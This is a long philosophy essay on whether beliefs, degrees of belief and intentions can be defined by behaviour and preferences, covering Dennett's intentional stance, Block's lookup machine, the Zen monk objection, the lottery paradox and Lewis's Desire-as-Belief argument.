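People take the intentional stance towards many things. They say that a chess computer wants to protect its rook, that a clam thinks it is in danger, and that some apple trees are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground, but that you can trick it into taking the second-best.

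If being well described as a believer is enough to be one, even the lectern at which Dennett was speaking seems to qualify. We could say it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. It should then keep still, and it does. Dennett excludes the lectern because treating it as an agent doesn't help us predict anything, since we already knew that it would keep still and invented the beliefs to fit.

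A thermostat is a less clear case. We might say it believes that the room is too cold and wants the boiler on. But the same device could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train, so only the equipment at either end makes its states about temperature. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its own fuel and finds the cheapest supplier. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs it could do without internal changes. Eventually, we can't think of any other setting in which it would work, and we say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room.

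Dennett thinks there is "no magic moment" in this process when real belief begins. In his view, people differ from thermostats only in degree, though the difference is enormous. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who finds it absurd to attribute beliefs to a thermostat, because it implies that a simple thermostat has hardly any. But someone who thinks having a belief is like having a virus will not accept that being a believer is a matter of degree.

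### What the Martians miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a more serious worry. Suppose some Martians can predict share prices days ahead by tracking particles, without ever thinking of anyone as buying or selling. They no more need the intentional stance to predict us than a good engineer needs it to predict a thermostat. If people count as believers only because other people are too bad at physics to predict them any other way, then whether they have beliefs depends on who is predicting them, and they are believers to us but not to the Martians.

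Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians can predict exactly how her fingers will move and her vocal cords will vibrate. But she could have dialled with a different finger or used different words, and the market would have reacted in the same way. The Martians won't see this unless they recognise that all these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares. Similarly, people don't understand a car engine unless they realise that many different devices could serve as its spark plugs.

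He also imagines a Martian and a human in a predicting contest. They overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking someone who is bringing the boss home for dinner to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn the car will take and every collision it will avoid. To the Martian, the human's ability to get the right answer from so little information would look like magic.

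### Patterns with mistakes in them

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, says more exactly what the Martians miss. His example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so that the picture shows five black bars, but some dots, chosen at random, have the wrong colour. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. One could instead send the rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions. For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if any description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can think of it.

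Suppose nine of the dots are wrong. Ten bits are enough to pick out one dot in 900, so listing the exceptions takes 90 bits, and the rule adds only a little. If 225 dots, a quarter of the total, are wrong, listing them takes 2,250 bits, which is more than sending every dot. But a more efficient code could still reduce the picture to about 730 bits, because a dot is three times as likely to follow the rule as to break it, so the bars are still real. If half the dots are wrong, no code will save anything on average, and the pattern is gone.

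On this account, Ana's beliefs and desires are part of a short description of her behaviour that allows for mistakes. If someone throws a brick at her, we can easily predict that she will duck because she sees it coming and doesn't want to be hit. Trying to predict this by tracing the light from the brick to her eyes and the signals from her eyes to her muscles would be hopeless.

Dennett's most vivid example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It is played on a grid of cells, each of which is on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Some groups of cells move across the grid, and with enough of them one could build a computer that plays chess, which would take up roughly ten trillion cells. The whole grid is visible, so anyone with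 enough patience could calculate each step perfectly. But someone who realised that the computer was playing chess could predict what it would do next by looking for a good move, and so avoid hundreds of thousands of rounds of calculation on trillions of cells. The prediction could be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and break the machine.

The example shows that a pattern of reasons and moves can be real in a world whose physics is completely known and does not include reasons. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which physicists have good reason to talk about even though nobody can find one by cutting an object open. Astrologers also claim to find patterns in people's lives, but he remarks that although people have got rich by selling those patterns, nobody has done so by betting on them.

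Having a short description of its behaviour can't be enough to make something a believer, since a pendulum's swing has a very short description too. A description in terms of beliefs has to improve on the other descriptions we could give. It doesn't for a lectern, because "it stays where it is" is shorter and predicts just as much.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the pattern in people's behaviour would be real only if there were a matching and clearer pattern in their brains, with a separate, sentence-like structure for each belief. In 1981 Dennett expected some version of this theory to prove correct, but he thought people would have beliefs even if it didn't. Many small processes might combine to produce behaviour that looks as if it came from a tidy set of beliefs. In Dennett's later view, language adds to this appearance, because speakers have to put vague states of mind into definite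 words.

### Two patterns in one person

Davidson compared rival interpretations of a speaker to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, but Dennett thinks this makes the disagreement between them look too harmless. Suppose Brown and Jones each interpret a woman, Ella. Both interpretations predict most of what she does, and each sometimes fails where the other succeeds. When Brown wrongly predicts whether she will order steak or lobster, he treats the error as noise, and Jones does the same with his own errors. They may even disagree about whether Ella will kill herself. Dennett holds that even after one of these predictions comes true, neither interpretation need be the truer account of what she believes and wants. On his view, her behaviour contains two real patterns, and nothing deeper settles which of them gives her actual beliefs.

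Lewis denied that two very different interpretations could fit all the constraints perfectly. Dennett needn't disagree, because neither Brown's interpretation nor Jones's fits perfectly. He can accept rival interpretations because he allows for errors, which he can do because he never required people to satisfy a list of axioms. Ramsey's and Savage's theorems, by contrast, don't apply to an agent who occasionally breaks one of their conditions.

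Dennett and Lewis also disagree about what evidence counts. Dennett admits that a close look at Ella in her last few seconds would favour Brown, and that a detailed enough study of her brain might have done so earlier. But he says anyone who relied on this would have given up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. Lewis's interpreter has all the physical facts from the start and is looking for inner states, so he can use any facts about her brain.

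It is hard to believe that there is no fact about whether Ella meant to harm herself. Dennett shows only that his account allows such cases, and he gives no example of a real person whom two such interpretations fit equally well over a long period. In *True Believers* he had called the threat of radically different interpretations "practically negligible" for human beings, citing the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison with codes. The longer a coded message is, the less likely that two unrelated decodings will both make sense.

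### Could the ideal interpreter be wrong?

Dennett's view is often put in terms of an ideal interpreter, who uses our usual methods of working out what people think but never gets tired or makes a slip. On this view, Ana believes something if and only if a well-informed ideal interpreter would say that she does. Byrne argues that such an interpreter could miss some of Ana's beliefs and credit her with others that she doesn't have.

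Suppose Ana is walking alone in a wood when she glimpses a rabbit in the long grass. For a moment, she believes that there is a rabbit ahead. She has seen plenty of rabbits, so she doesn't stop or even blink, and she has forgotten it by the time she gets home. An interpreter who watched her the whole time could not tell that she had held this belief, because she behaved just as she would have if she had not noticed the rabbit. If someone asked her later, she would sincerely say that she had seen no rabbits.

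An interpreter can also attribute too much. Ana looks at a cup in good light, says that there is a cup on the table and reaches for it when the tea is ready. But she may think that someone is tricking her with an illusion of a cup, and be pretending to fall for it. This is far-fetched, but her actual behaviour doesn't rule it out.

Byrne gives stranger examples. One believer gives off rays that confuse any interpreter who comes near. Another believes that nobody is interpreting him, because he has excellent senses and good evidence that nobody is observing him. If an interpreter turned up, he would notice and stop believing it. An ideal version of Ana's English neighbour, using only his everyday methods, might also be unable to learn Chinese, and would then miss much of what people in China believe.

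The natural reply is to consider what Ana *would* have done. If she had met a hunter just after passing the rabbit, she might have told him about it. Byrne accepts that such facts matter, but objects that ordinary interpreters can't learn all of them by watching what Ana does, so an interpreter who knew them all would no longer be an ideal version of us.

This is a good objection to defining belief by what an interpreter would judge. Dennett can avoid much of it by leaving the interpreter out. According to *Real Patterns*, a pattern can exist even if nobody can find it, so he could say that Ana's belief about the rabbit belongs to a pattern in everything she would do, including what she would tell a hunter. Byrne does not argue against this, since his target is only the claim about interpreters, not the claim that people's dispositions to behave determine what they believe. But this reply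 gives up the attractive idea that a careful observer could always find out what someone thinks.

### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine to show that having all the right dispositions would not be enough. Its makers write down and store every sensible conversation that would fit into a set time, say an hour. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything said so far and types out the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person for the whole hour. Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because its makers did all the thinking when they decided which conversations were sensible.

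Byrne discusses a similar example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a computer on Mars controls a human body whose brain has been removed. The computer stores a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do given any past history and present stimulation, and it moves the body accordingly. Peacocke says that the body has no beliefs and is just a puppet.

Dennett's definition implies that the machine and the body do have beliefs, because the intentional stance would predict their behaviour very well. He gives a partial answer when he discusses *combinatorial explosion*, the way possibilities multiply as a system has to deal with more things. If there were only 100 sensible remarks at any point in a conversation, there would be 100²⁵, or 10⁵⁰, conversations of 25 remarks, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. So nobody could build Block's machine, and anything of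 a reasonable size that talks as well as a person must work in some other way. Dennett concludes that the brain, which is finite and compact, must have some efficient way of representing the world.

This explains why we can safely treat anyone we meet as a thinker. But it doesn't answer Block, who knew that nobody could build the machine. Dennett says that predictability is *all there is* to being a believer, and an imaginary case can refute a claim like that. Dennett can either insist that the machine would have beliefs or add a condition about how a believer works inside.

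Byrne points out that interpretationists can add such a condition by telling the ideal interpreter about any inner facts that would disqualify someone. They would run into trouble only if it mattered that the Martians could think, because the interpreter would then have to know whether the Martians had minds of their own or were puppets of the Venusians, who might be puppets of the Plutonians. Byrne thinks the Martians are irrelevant, because our opinion of the body's mental life shouldn't change if we shrank the computer and put it inside the body's skull. He also finds it debatable whether Peacocke's opinion is correct. However, moving the computer removes only the suspicion that somebody else is in control. The computer would still look up all the body's movements in a list, which was what troubled Block. If that disqualifies the body, being well described as a believer is not enough to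 be one.

### The monk who wants nothing

Block's machine suggests that Dennett's definition counts too many things as believers, but views that tie degrees of belief to preferences may exclude some people who have beliefs. In 2007 the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who believes that the mountain he is looking at is Everest and not K2. He is indifferent between all things, so he has no reason to accept or refuse any bet about the mountain. They argued that if such a monk is even conceivable, no account that ties degrees of belief to preferences by definition can be right. They concluded that we should take degree of belief as a *primitive*, a notion we use without defining it in other terms.

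The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a ticket pays the monk £1 if the mountain is Everest and nothing if it isn't, and both results have utility *k* for him. If his degree of belief is *p*, the ticket's expected utility is *pk* + (1 − *p*)*k*, which equals *k* whatever *p* is. Savage excludes people like the monk from his theorem with his fifth postulate, which says that the agent is not indifferent between all consequences.

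People with plenty of preferences can raise the same problem as the monk, because many sets of preferences fit more than one set of degrees of belief. Ana's ranking of the possible results of her job application was an example. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, therefore thinks it misses the point to object that the monk isn't possible because he would surely prefer an end to suffering to a kick in the shins.

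Elliott therefore agrees that a person's present preferences don't always determine what she believes, but he doubts that many people thought they did. Ramsey called the degree of a belief a causal property of it, which suggests that preferences result from beliefs. The statistician Peter Walley writes as if beliefs were dispositions to bet, but adds a few pages later that there may be more to them. The philosopher Patrick Maher holds that a set of degrees of belief is correct if it belongs to the best interpretation of someone's preferences, and he allows other standards when preferences don't settle which set is correct.

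It isn't obvious what those other standards could be in the monk's case. Elliott imagines two monks, Zee and Zed, who have lived in the same community and seen the same things, and who want nothing. Zee believes to degree 0.9 that the mountain is Everest, and Zed believes it to degree 0.8. Lewis's interpreter would ask how each would behave if he received new evidence, but both would remain indifferent whatever they learned. Charity gives no reason to assign them different beliefs either, because they have had the same experiences. Elliott grants that the evidence may support only one degree of belief, which would make at least one monk irrational, but replies that irrational people have beliefs too.

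### Giving the monk desires

Elliott's solution is to ask what the monks would prefer if they had their present beliefs but different desires. He explains this with a robot called Robo, built to follow a decision theory much like expected utility theory. We can see two compartments inside Robo's head, labelled "bel" and "des", each of which can be in many states. The two states together determine what Robo prefers. Different combinations can produce the same preferences, so we can't tell which state "bel" is in from his preferences alone.

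But suppose we can work out what would happen if we changed one compartment and left the other as it was. For each state of "bel", we list all the sets of preferences Robo would have as "des" went through all its states. We then use the decision theory to make a similar list for each set of degrees of belief, showing which preferences those beliefs could produce when combined with various desires, and compare the lists. If no two sets of degrees of belief have the same list, each state of "bel" has only one interpretation, even if Robo wants nothing at the moment.

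To see why the lists should differ, suppose we give Zee and Zed desires, so that for both of them a week in Lisbon has a utility of 1, a week at the coast 0.9 and a week at home 0. We then offer them the gamble "Lisbon if the mountain is Everest, home if it isn't". The gamble is worth 0.9 to Zee, so he is indifferent between it and the coast, but only 0.8 to Zed, so he prefers the coast. Elliott argues that if two people's degrees of belief differ at all, there are always desires that would separate them in this way.

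People don't fit as neatly as Robo does, so Elliott, like Lewis, accepts an approximate fit and looks at what a state does in a typical member of the kind when everything is working properly. Zee believes that the mountain is Everest because he is in a state that would lead a normal human being with normal desires to bet on Everest.

This answers Eriksson and Hájek's argument as they stated it. Elliott's account ties degrees of belief to preferences by definition, yet it allows for the monk and even implies that he is possible. It also gives a reason to deny that Block's machine has beliefs, since nothing inside the machine corresponds to a belief that its makers could keep while changing its desires. To give it different desires, they would have to write a new list of conversations.

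But the calculation with Lisbon and the coast assumes that each holiday has the same utility whether or not the mountain is Everest. Suppose instead that everything is worth only a third as much to the monks if the mountain is *not* Everest. To compensate, we triple the weight of that possibility in their beliefs. The odds that Zee gives to Everest change from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, and Zed's change from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3, so their degrees of belief are now 0.75 and about 0.57. Whatever desires we give them, these changes leave all their preferences the same. We can therefore show that Zee is more confident than Zed, but we can't find out how confident either of them is without deciding whether their utilities vary with the circumstances.

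Elliott also assumes that we know what the preferences are about. An interpreter who started from bodily movements might swap two possibilities throughout both compartments, as in the case of Ana's distant friend, and find no difference in behaviour.

Finally, the monk counts as a believer partly because other human beings have desires. A whole species of monks who never wanted anything is a harder case for Elliott. None of their states would typically produce preferences, so it seems none could be a belief. Elliott would probably accept this, since he says a state with no such connection to preferences "just ain't partial belief". But Eriksson and Hájek would no doubt find this species as easy to imagine as a single monk.

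### What else beliefs do

Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, gives a different reason for not defining degrees of belief by preferences. He criticizes two arguments that people's degrees of belief ought to obey the laws of probability. One relies on representation theorems, and the other on the bets a cunning bettor could use to exploit people who break those laws. Both base a conclusion about what it is reasonable to believe on claims about what it is reasonable to prefer. Christensen thinks this step depends on questionable claims about what belief is.

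Christensen, in passages that Elliott quotes, points out that degrees of belief also affect behaviour in ways that don't involve weighing up options. Someone may come across well at a party because she is confident that people will like her, and an athlete may do badly because he doubts that he can succeed. Neither of them chose to do well or badly. Elliott adds the placebo effect, in which patients get better partly because they expect to. Beliefs also respond to evidence. Christensen finds it "highly suspicious" to define degrees of belief by just one of these connections.

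Elliott agrees that the other roles matter, but thinks the roles can have different weights. Suppose there are three roles, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and that to count as a particular belief, a state must fill roles whose weights add up to at least 4. No state can reach 4 without the first role, because the other two add up to only 3. The first role isn't enough by itself either, so a full definition has to mention all three. Elliott thinks guiding preferences is like the role with a weight of 3, so a state could be a belief even if it had nothing to do with placebos, but not if it had nothing to do with preferences.

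He gives the example of a child who has every reason to think there is no werewolf in the closet, but behaves as if there were one. We say that the child believes in the werewolf, so we seem to give more weight to behaviour than to evidence. This example isn't decisive, since one could also say that the child knows the closet is empty and is frightened anyway.

His other argument is better. Any account of degrees of belief should explain why we can put numbers on them, and Ramsey's formula does so. If we set the worse result of a bet on rain at 0 and the better result at 1, Ana's degree of belief in rain is the value she gives the bet on that scale. This explains why degrees of belief have a top and a bottom, and what it means to believe one thing twice as strongly as another. It also lets us compare two people's degrees of belief. The athlete's nerves and the patient's recovery may depend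 on how confident they are, but these effects don't provide a scale for measuring confidence.

### People who break the axioms

Meacham and Weisberg object that real people don't satisfy the conditions of the representation theorems. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in the 1950s. Imagine a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, and four options:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
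|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| B | nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| C | £1 million | £1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | £5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, but prefer D to C. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle. A and B give the same result on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so only the first eleven tickets should matter, and on those A is the same as C and B is the same as D. No combination of degrees of belief and utilities for these sums of money would make both preferences maximise expected utility. If having degrees of belief required satisfying Savage's postulates, these people would have none.

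Dennett can treat the preference for D over C as one more wrong dot in an otherwise clear pattern. Elliott points out that Ramsey and Savage never said that people must satisfy their axioms to have beliefs. In his argument about the cunning bettor, Ramsey even assumes that some people's beliefs break the laws of probability. Elliott adds that most of the theories economists have proposed in place of expected utility keep its main structure and add something for attitudes to risk. On nearly all of them, how much someone values a ticket on rain still depends on how strongly she believes it will rain.

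That is enough to show that people who choose as Allais described have degrees of belief, but not what those degrees are. Someone who believes to degree 0.36 that it will rain, and has a particular attitude to risk, may choose exactly like someone who believes it to degree 0.6. Elliott says he doesn't know what the right decision theory will look like, and until somebody does, it will remain unclear which number a person's choices reveal.

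Meacham and Weisberg also object that a person may not have the degrees of belief she can be described as having. Zynda's alternative descriptions illustrate the same problem. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems don't guarantee that the probabilities constructed from someone's preferences are her degrees of belief. He would rather first justify probabilities without mentioning preferences, by arguing that they bring a person's beliefs closer to the truth, and then work out how they should guide her choices.

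Dennett has a reply to the example of the cash machine that can be described as a tireless human teller. If we took that description seriously, we would expect the machine to tell us the way to the station when asked and to leave the building in a fire. It does neither, so the description predicts well only when we ask the machine about cash. But this reply depends on the description making false predictions, so it doesn't help when two descriptions predict exactly the same behaviour, as they do for Holmes before and after the blow to his head.

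Elliott can go further, because he looks for states inside a person and asks what they typically do. If Holmes now has the brain state that normally goes with Moriarty's beliefs, Elliott can say that Holmes has those beliefs, even though his preferences haven't changed. A theorem about preferences then only helps to describe the role that a state must play, and doesn't show whether anything in Holmes's head plays it.

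### Leaving degree of belief undefined

Eriksson and Hájek's proposal avoids all these objections because it doesn't define degree of belief. Every theory must leave some notions undefined, and an undefined notion can still be useful. Someone who takes degree of belief as primitive can say that it usually guides choices, responds to evidence and affects how people perform, without deciding which of these connections is essential.

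Elliott's point about numbers is the main difficulty for this view. Suppose Ana is in one condition when she believes something to degree 0.5, and in another when she believes it to degree 0.6. If no relation between the two conditions explains why the second is a stronger belief, the numbers seem to be mere labels. Elliott thinks this is possible but unlikely. Someone who takes degree of belief as primitive might answer that the order comes from comparisons of confidence, which are equally primitive. They could then use Ramsey's method to measure Ana's confidence that it will rain, but they would need another way to explain what makes the monk's confidence about Everest 0.9 rather than 0.8.

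## Are degrees of belief and preferences enough to explain what people do?

Someone who leaves degree of belief undefined may still hope to explain action using only degrees of belief and preferences. People use other mental notions too when they say that Ana believes the greengrocer's shuts at six, intends to go there after work, thinks it would be good to eat more fruit, and turns left at the corner out of habit. But her degrees of belief and utilities determine which option has the highest expected utility, and decision theory predicts that she will take it. If the prediction is right, the other notions seem unnecessary for explaining what she does. We could define some of them in terms of degrees of belief and preferences, and drop the rest.

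This argument depends on the assumption that predicting which option someone takes is enough to explain what she does. Plain belief, intention, judgements of value and habit each give a different reason to doubt that assumption.

### Simply believing something

In *Dracula Meets Wolfman*, Jeffrey (1970) was happy to drop the ordinary notion of belief. He granted that little of it survives in the notion of a degree of belief, but thought Ramsey had already taken what was useful in it. *Convergence in Radical Probabilism* (2022) describes his wider view that degrees of belief are what matter in the theory of knowledge and hardly ever amount to certainty.

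Kyburg points out in *Full Belief* that Ana has to give evidence a probability of 1 to conditionalise on it, so she seems to need certainties after all. Jeffrey's solution was a more general rule, which lets her learn something without becoming certain of anything. Suppose she glimpses the sky through a dirty window and becomes confident to degree 0.8 that there are dark clouds. If her degree of belief in rain is 0.9 given dark clouds and 0.2 given none, her overall degree of belief in rain should now be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

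Other philosophers want to keep plain belief and define it in terms of degrees of belief, most simply as a degree of belief of 1. Genin reports several objections to this definition in *Full & Partial Belief*. Someone who believes that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth president of the United States would have to accept a bet that pays a dollar if he was and costs a million if he wasn't. She could also never change her mind by conditionalising, since a probability of 1 stays at 1 whatever she learns. *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* describes some advantages of the definition, such as its precision, but concedes that it seems to leave people with too few beliefs.

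On the *threshold* definition, Ana believes something if her degree of belief in it is at least some high number, say 0.99. The best-known problem with this is Kyburg's *lottery paradox*. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. Ana's degree of belief that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so she believes that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. If she may combine her beliefs, she believes that every ticket will lose, even though she also believes that one will win.

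A higher threshold doesn't help, because a larger lottery brings the paradox back. Kyburg concluded that people shouldn't always combine their beliefs. Ana could then believe that none of the first ten tickets will win (probability 0.99) but not that none of the first eleven will (probability 0.989). This is consistent but odd, because if she accepts each step of an argument, she would normally expect to have to accept the conclusion.

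Hannes Leitgeb has proposed that a rational person believes something only if its probability would stay high whatever she learned, as long as the new information was compatible with what she already believes. This excludes the belief that ticket 1 will lose. If Ana learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2, her degree of belief that ticket 1 would lose would drop to one half. But Genin describes a doctor whose degree of belief that a patient will live exactly *n* months is 1 in 2ⁿ. The doctor is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the patient will die within a year, yet Leitgeb's condition doesn't allow her to believe it. The condition also depends on what the person already believes, so it restricts which beliefs are rational without defining belief.

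Even in cases that don't involve lotteries, someone's degree of belief in a claim may not settle whether they believe it outright. Suppose a bus hit Ana's parked car in the night. In one case, she knows only that the blue company runs 90 per cent of the local buses. In another, the blue company and a rival run equal numbers of buses, and a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time says that the bus was blue. Ana's degree of belief that the bus was blue is 0.9 in both cases. Lara Buchak argues that Ana can reasonably believe this outright only in the second case.

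### What one can take for granted

A subtler definition lets the threshold depend on what is at stake. Weatherson (2005), in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, proposed that someone believes a proposition if assuming it to be true would not change her preferences among the options that matter to her at the time. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, find similar definitions in the work of Dorit Ganson, and of Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath. For Ganson, believing something is being willing to act as if it were true in all or most circumstances. For Fantl and McGrath, it is being confident enough of something for it to be one's reason for any of the relevant actions.

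Ross and Schroeder give the example of Sarah, who has been told that the sandwich on the right of the fridge contains almond butter. It looks just like another that contains peanut butter. Suppose her degree of belief in what she was told is 0.99, and that serving her guest almond butter has a utility of 10, tuna 8 and peanut butter 5. Serving the sandwich on the right has an expected utility of 9.95, so she prefers it to the tuna, as she would if she were certain. Now suppose the guest has a severe allergy, and peanut butter has a utility of −10,000. The expected utility is now about −90, so she serves the tuna, although she would prefer to serve the sandwich on the right if she assumed that it contained almond butter. On Weatherson's definition, she therefore believes what she was told in the first case but not in the second, although her evidence and her degree of belief are the same.

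If this definition worked, it would reduce plain belief to degrees of belief and preferences. Weatherson (2024) explains in *Belief* why he gave it up. Most propositions make no difference to anything a person is deciding, so assuming them changes none of her preferences. For this reason, his definition also required a degree of belief above one half. But his degree of belief that his next die roll will be 4 or less is two thirds, and usually nothing he cares about depends on the roll. The definition therefore implied that he believed it would be 4 or less, when he only thinks this is fairly likely.

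His new account is about how people reason. Sully, a baseball fan, remembers that the Boston Red Sox won the World Series in 2004. He can have either a ticket that pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year or one that pays $60 if the 2004 champions win this year. He chooses the second because he sees at once that it can't pay less and might pay more. His friend Mack wonders whether it was really 2004, decides that it very probably was, and chooses the same ticket. Sully takes the date for granted, while Mack only gives it a high probability.

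Savage's omelette example requires something like Sully's reasoning. His table leaves out the possibility that one of the first five eggs is rotten, or that John drops the bowl. Ross and Schroeder quote Savage's admission that uncertain consequences have to play the role of certain ones, since nobody could list every possibility. People also can't calculate whether each possibility is safe to ignore, because that calculation would have to ignore some possibilities too. They must therefore have an automatic tendency to treat some uncertain things as true, which they can override when a mistake would be serious. Ross and Schroeder think belief consists at least partly in this tendency.

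Their account also explains how a belief can be wrong. Ana is mistaken if she believes that the shop is open and it isn't, but if she only believes it to degree 0.99, she can say that she never ruled out that it was closed.

It is less clear whether plain belief changes with the stakes. Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but wouldn't bet her life on it to win a penny. Ross and Schroeder find it absurd that she would stop believing it as soon as someone offered her the bet. Weatherson accepts that she would. He argues that if she kept the belief, she would believe that the bet would win her a penny and lose her nothing, and want the penny, but still rationally refuse.

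Defenders of a reduction can reply, as Weatherson argued in 2005, that the mind is unlikely to have separate systems for representing things as probable and as true. That seems right, but taking something for granted could be a way of *using* a single system. The reduction could also go the other way. Lennertz (2025) describes a view on which believing to degree 0.5 that a parcel has arrived is just believing that there is a 50 per cent probability that it has. Jackson and Tan, in *Epistemic Akrasia and Belief-Credence Dualism*, argue that neither attitude reduces to the other, because someone can believe something while having a low degree of belief in it, and so think that she shouldn't believe it.

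We need plain belief, or something very like it, to explain how people with limited time reach their decisions. We can predict which ticket Sully and Mack take without it, and an ideal agent who considered every possibility could also do without it.

### Deciding in advance

Expected utility theory identifies an agent's best options, but when two are equally good it doesn't determine which she should take. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, observes that people often settle such questions ahead of time. In one of his examples, a driver can reach San Francisco by two equally good highways, 280 and 101. Once he decides on 280, he stops thinking about 101 and can arrange to have lunch with someone who lives along 280, even though he hasn't discovered that 280 is better.

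According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Davidson at first tried to do without intentions as separate states. On this view, saying that Ana went out with the intention of buying fruit just explains her action by a desire and a belief. He later saw that this left out people who intend to do something but have not yet taken any steps, such as someone who means to review a book but hasn't opened it.

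Intentions also have to fit together in a way that desires don't. Bratman can reasonably want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, knowing there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both. Plans help people coordinate what they do over time and with others, and a plan that nobody could carry out can't help them do that.

An observer who sees someone try to do a thing, and do it on purpose, can't be sure that they intended exactly that. Bratman imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but he tries for both because this improves his chances of hitting one. If he hits the first target by skill, he hits it intentionally. But he was trying just as hard to hit the second, so if he intended to hit the first, he must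 also have intended to hit the second, and those intentions would be inconsistent. Since his strategy is sensible, Bratman concludes that he didn't intend to hit either one.

Several philosophers have replied that intentions consist of desires and beliefs. On Robert Audi's account, anyone who comes to intend something comes to want it more than the alternatives. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, objects that reductive accounts break the usual link between preferring something and judging it preferable. For example, on Audi's account the driver must now prefer 280, although he still thinks 101 is just as good.

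*The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) gives a more detailed reduction of intention to desire and belief. On this account, Ana intends to get to the library if two conditions hold. First, she wants to be there and believes that a situation will arise in which doing something, such as catching a bus, would make this more likely. Second, once she thought that the situation had arrived, this desire and belief would lead her to act without further reasoning.

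Sinhababu explains the settling effect of intentions by people's beliefs about what they will do. Suppose Mike is sure at eight in the morning that at noon he will get an urge to go to the library, and will go. He has no wish to go now, but he won't plan to do anything else at noon, just as he won't make plans that require him to be Pope. People also rarely reconsider their intentions, but Sinhababu thinks this needs little explanation, since they rarely reconsider anything without a reason. When they do reconsider an intention, it is often because a desire has changed in strength. For example, someone who intends to eat three pies in a contest may think again after the first.

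This explains why the driver arranges lunch along 280 once he believes he will take it, but it doesn't explain as well why he keeps to 280 before he has arranged anything. Sinhababu says that when two desires are about equally strong, small fluctuations can change which is stronger, as when Tanya switches between vodka and tequila on her way to the bar. But drivers who have chosen between equally good roads don't usually waver like this. Michael Ridge suggested adding a desire not to deliberate further. Sinhababu rejects this because such a desire would make people monitor their own thoughts, whereas they normally just stop deliberating.

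Even if Sinhababu's reduction succeeds, it uses more than the degrees of belief and utilities in decision theory. Two drivers could have the same utilities and both be sure that they will take 280, one because he has decided to and the other because he knows he always drifts into that lane. Only the first intends to take it. Sinhababu can distinguish them by how their desires and beliefs are poised to cause action, but their degrees of belief and utilities don't include this difference.

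Intentions matter most to agents who can't keep recalculating what to do. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) designed a computer architecture that represents intentions alongside beliefs and desires, for agents with limited resources. Sinhababu accepts that machines could have intentions separate from their beliefs and desires, and claims only that human intentions consist of desires and beliefs. Even if he is right, we can't ignore human intentions, because someone who knew only Ana's utilities would often not know which of two equally good plans she had adopted.

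### Thinking that something is good

Suppose Ana visits her grandmother because she thinks it would be good to go. David Hume held that beliefs move people only with the help of desires, so Ana's belief alone could not explain her visit. Lewis agreed, and *Doing What Is Best* quotes his statement of the view that "we are moved entirely by desires". An opponent could say that wanting something is just believing it is good. Beliefs about what is good would then replace desires, and decision theory would need only degrees of belief.

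In 1988 and 1996 Lewis argued that the simplest version of this idea, which he called *Desire as Belief*, is inconsistent with decision theory. On this version, the strength of a rational person's desire for something equals her degree of belief that it would be good. In a simplified form of the argument, there are four possibilities, since Ana will or won't visit, and a visit would or wouldn't be good. She then learns that she will visit or a visit would be good, or both. Conditionalising on this rules out the possibility that she won't visit and a visit wouldn't be good.

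| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| She visits, and a visit would be good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| She visits, and it would not be good | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| She doesn't visit, and it would be good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| She doesn't visit, and it would not be good | 0.2 | 0 |

Lewis assumes that learning that something is true doesn't change how desirable it is (*Invariance*). Ana's degree of belief that a visit would be good is 0.6, so she wants to visit to degree 0.6. If she learned that she would visit, her degree of belief that the visit would be good would still be 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, so there is no conflict.

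After the news, her degree of belief that a visit would be good is 0.75, so she should want to visit to degree 0.75. But if she now learned that she would visit, her degree of belief that it was good would fall to 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6. By Desire as Belief, her desire should fall to 0.6 too, but by Invariance it should stay at 0.75. The same problem arises for almost any starting numbers, so a rational person can't keep satisfying both principles as she learns things.

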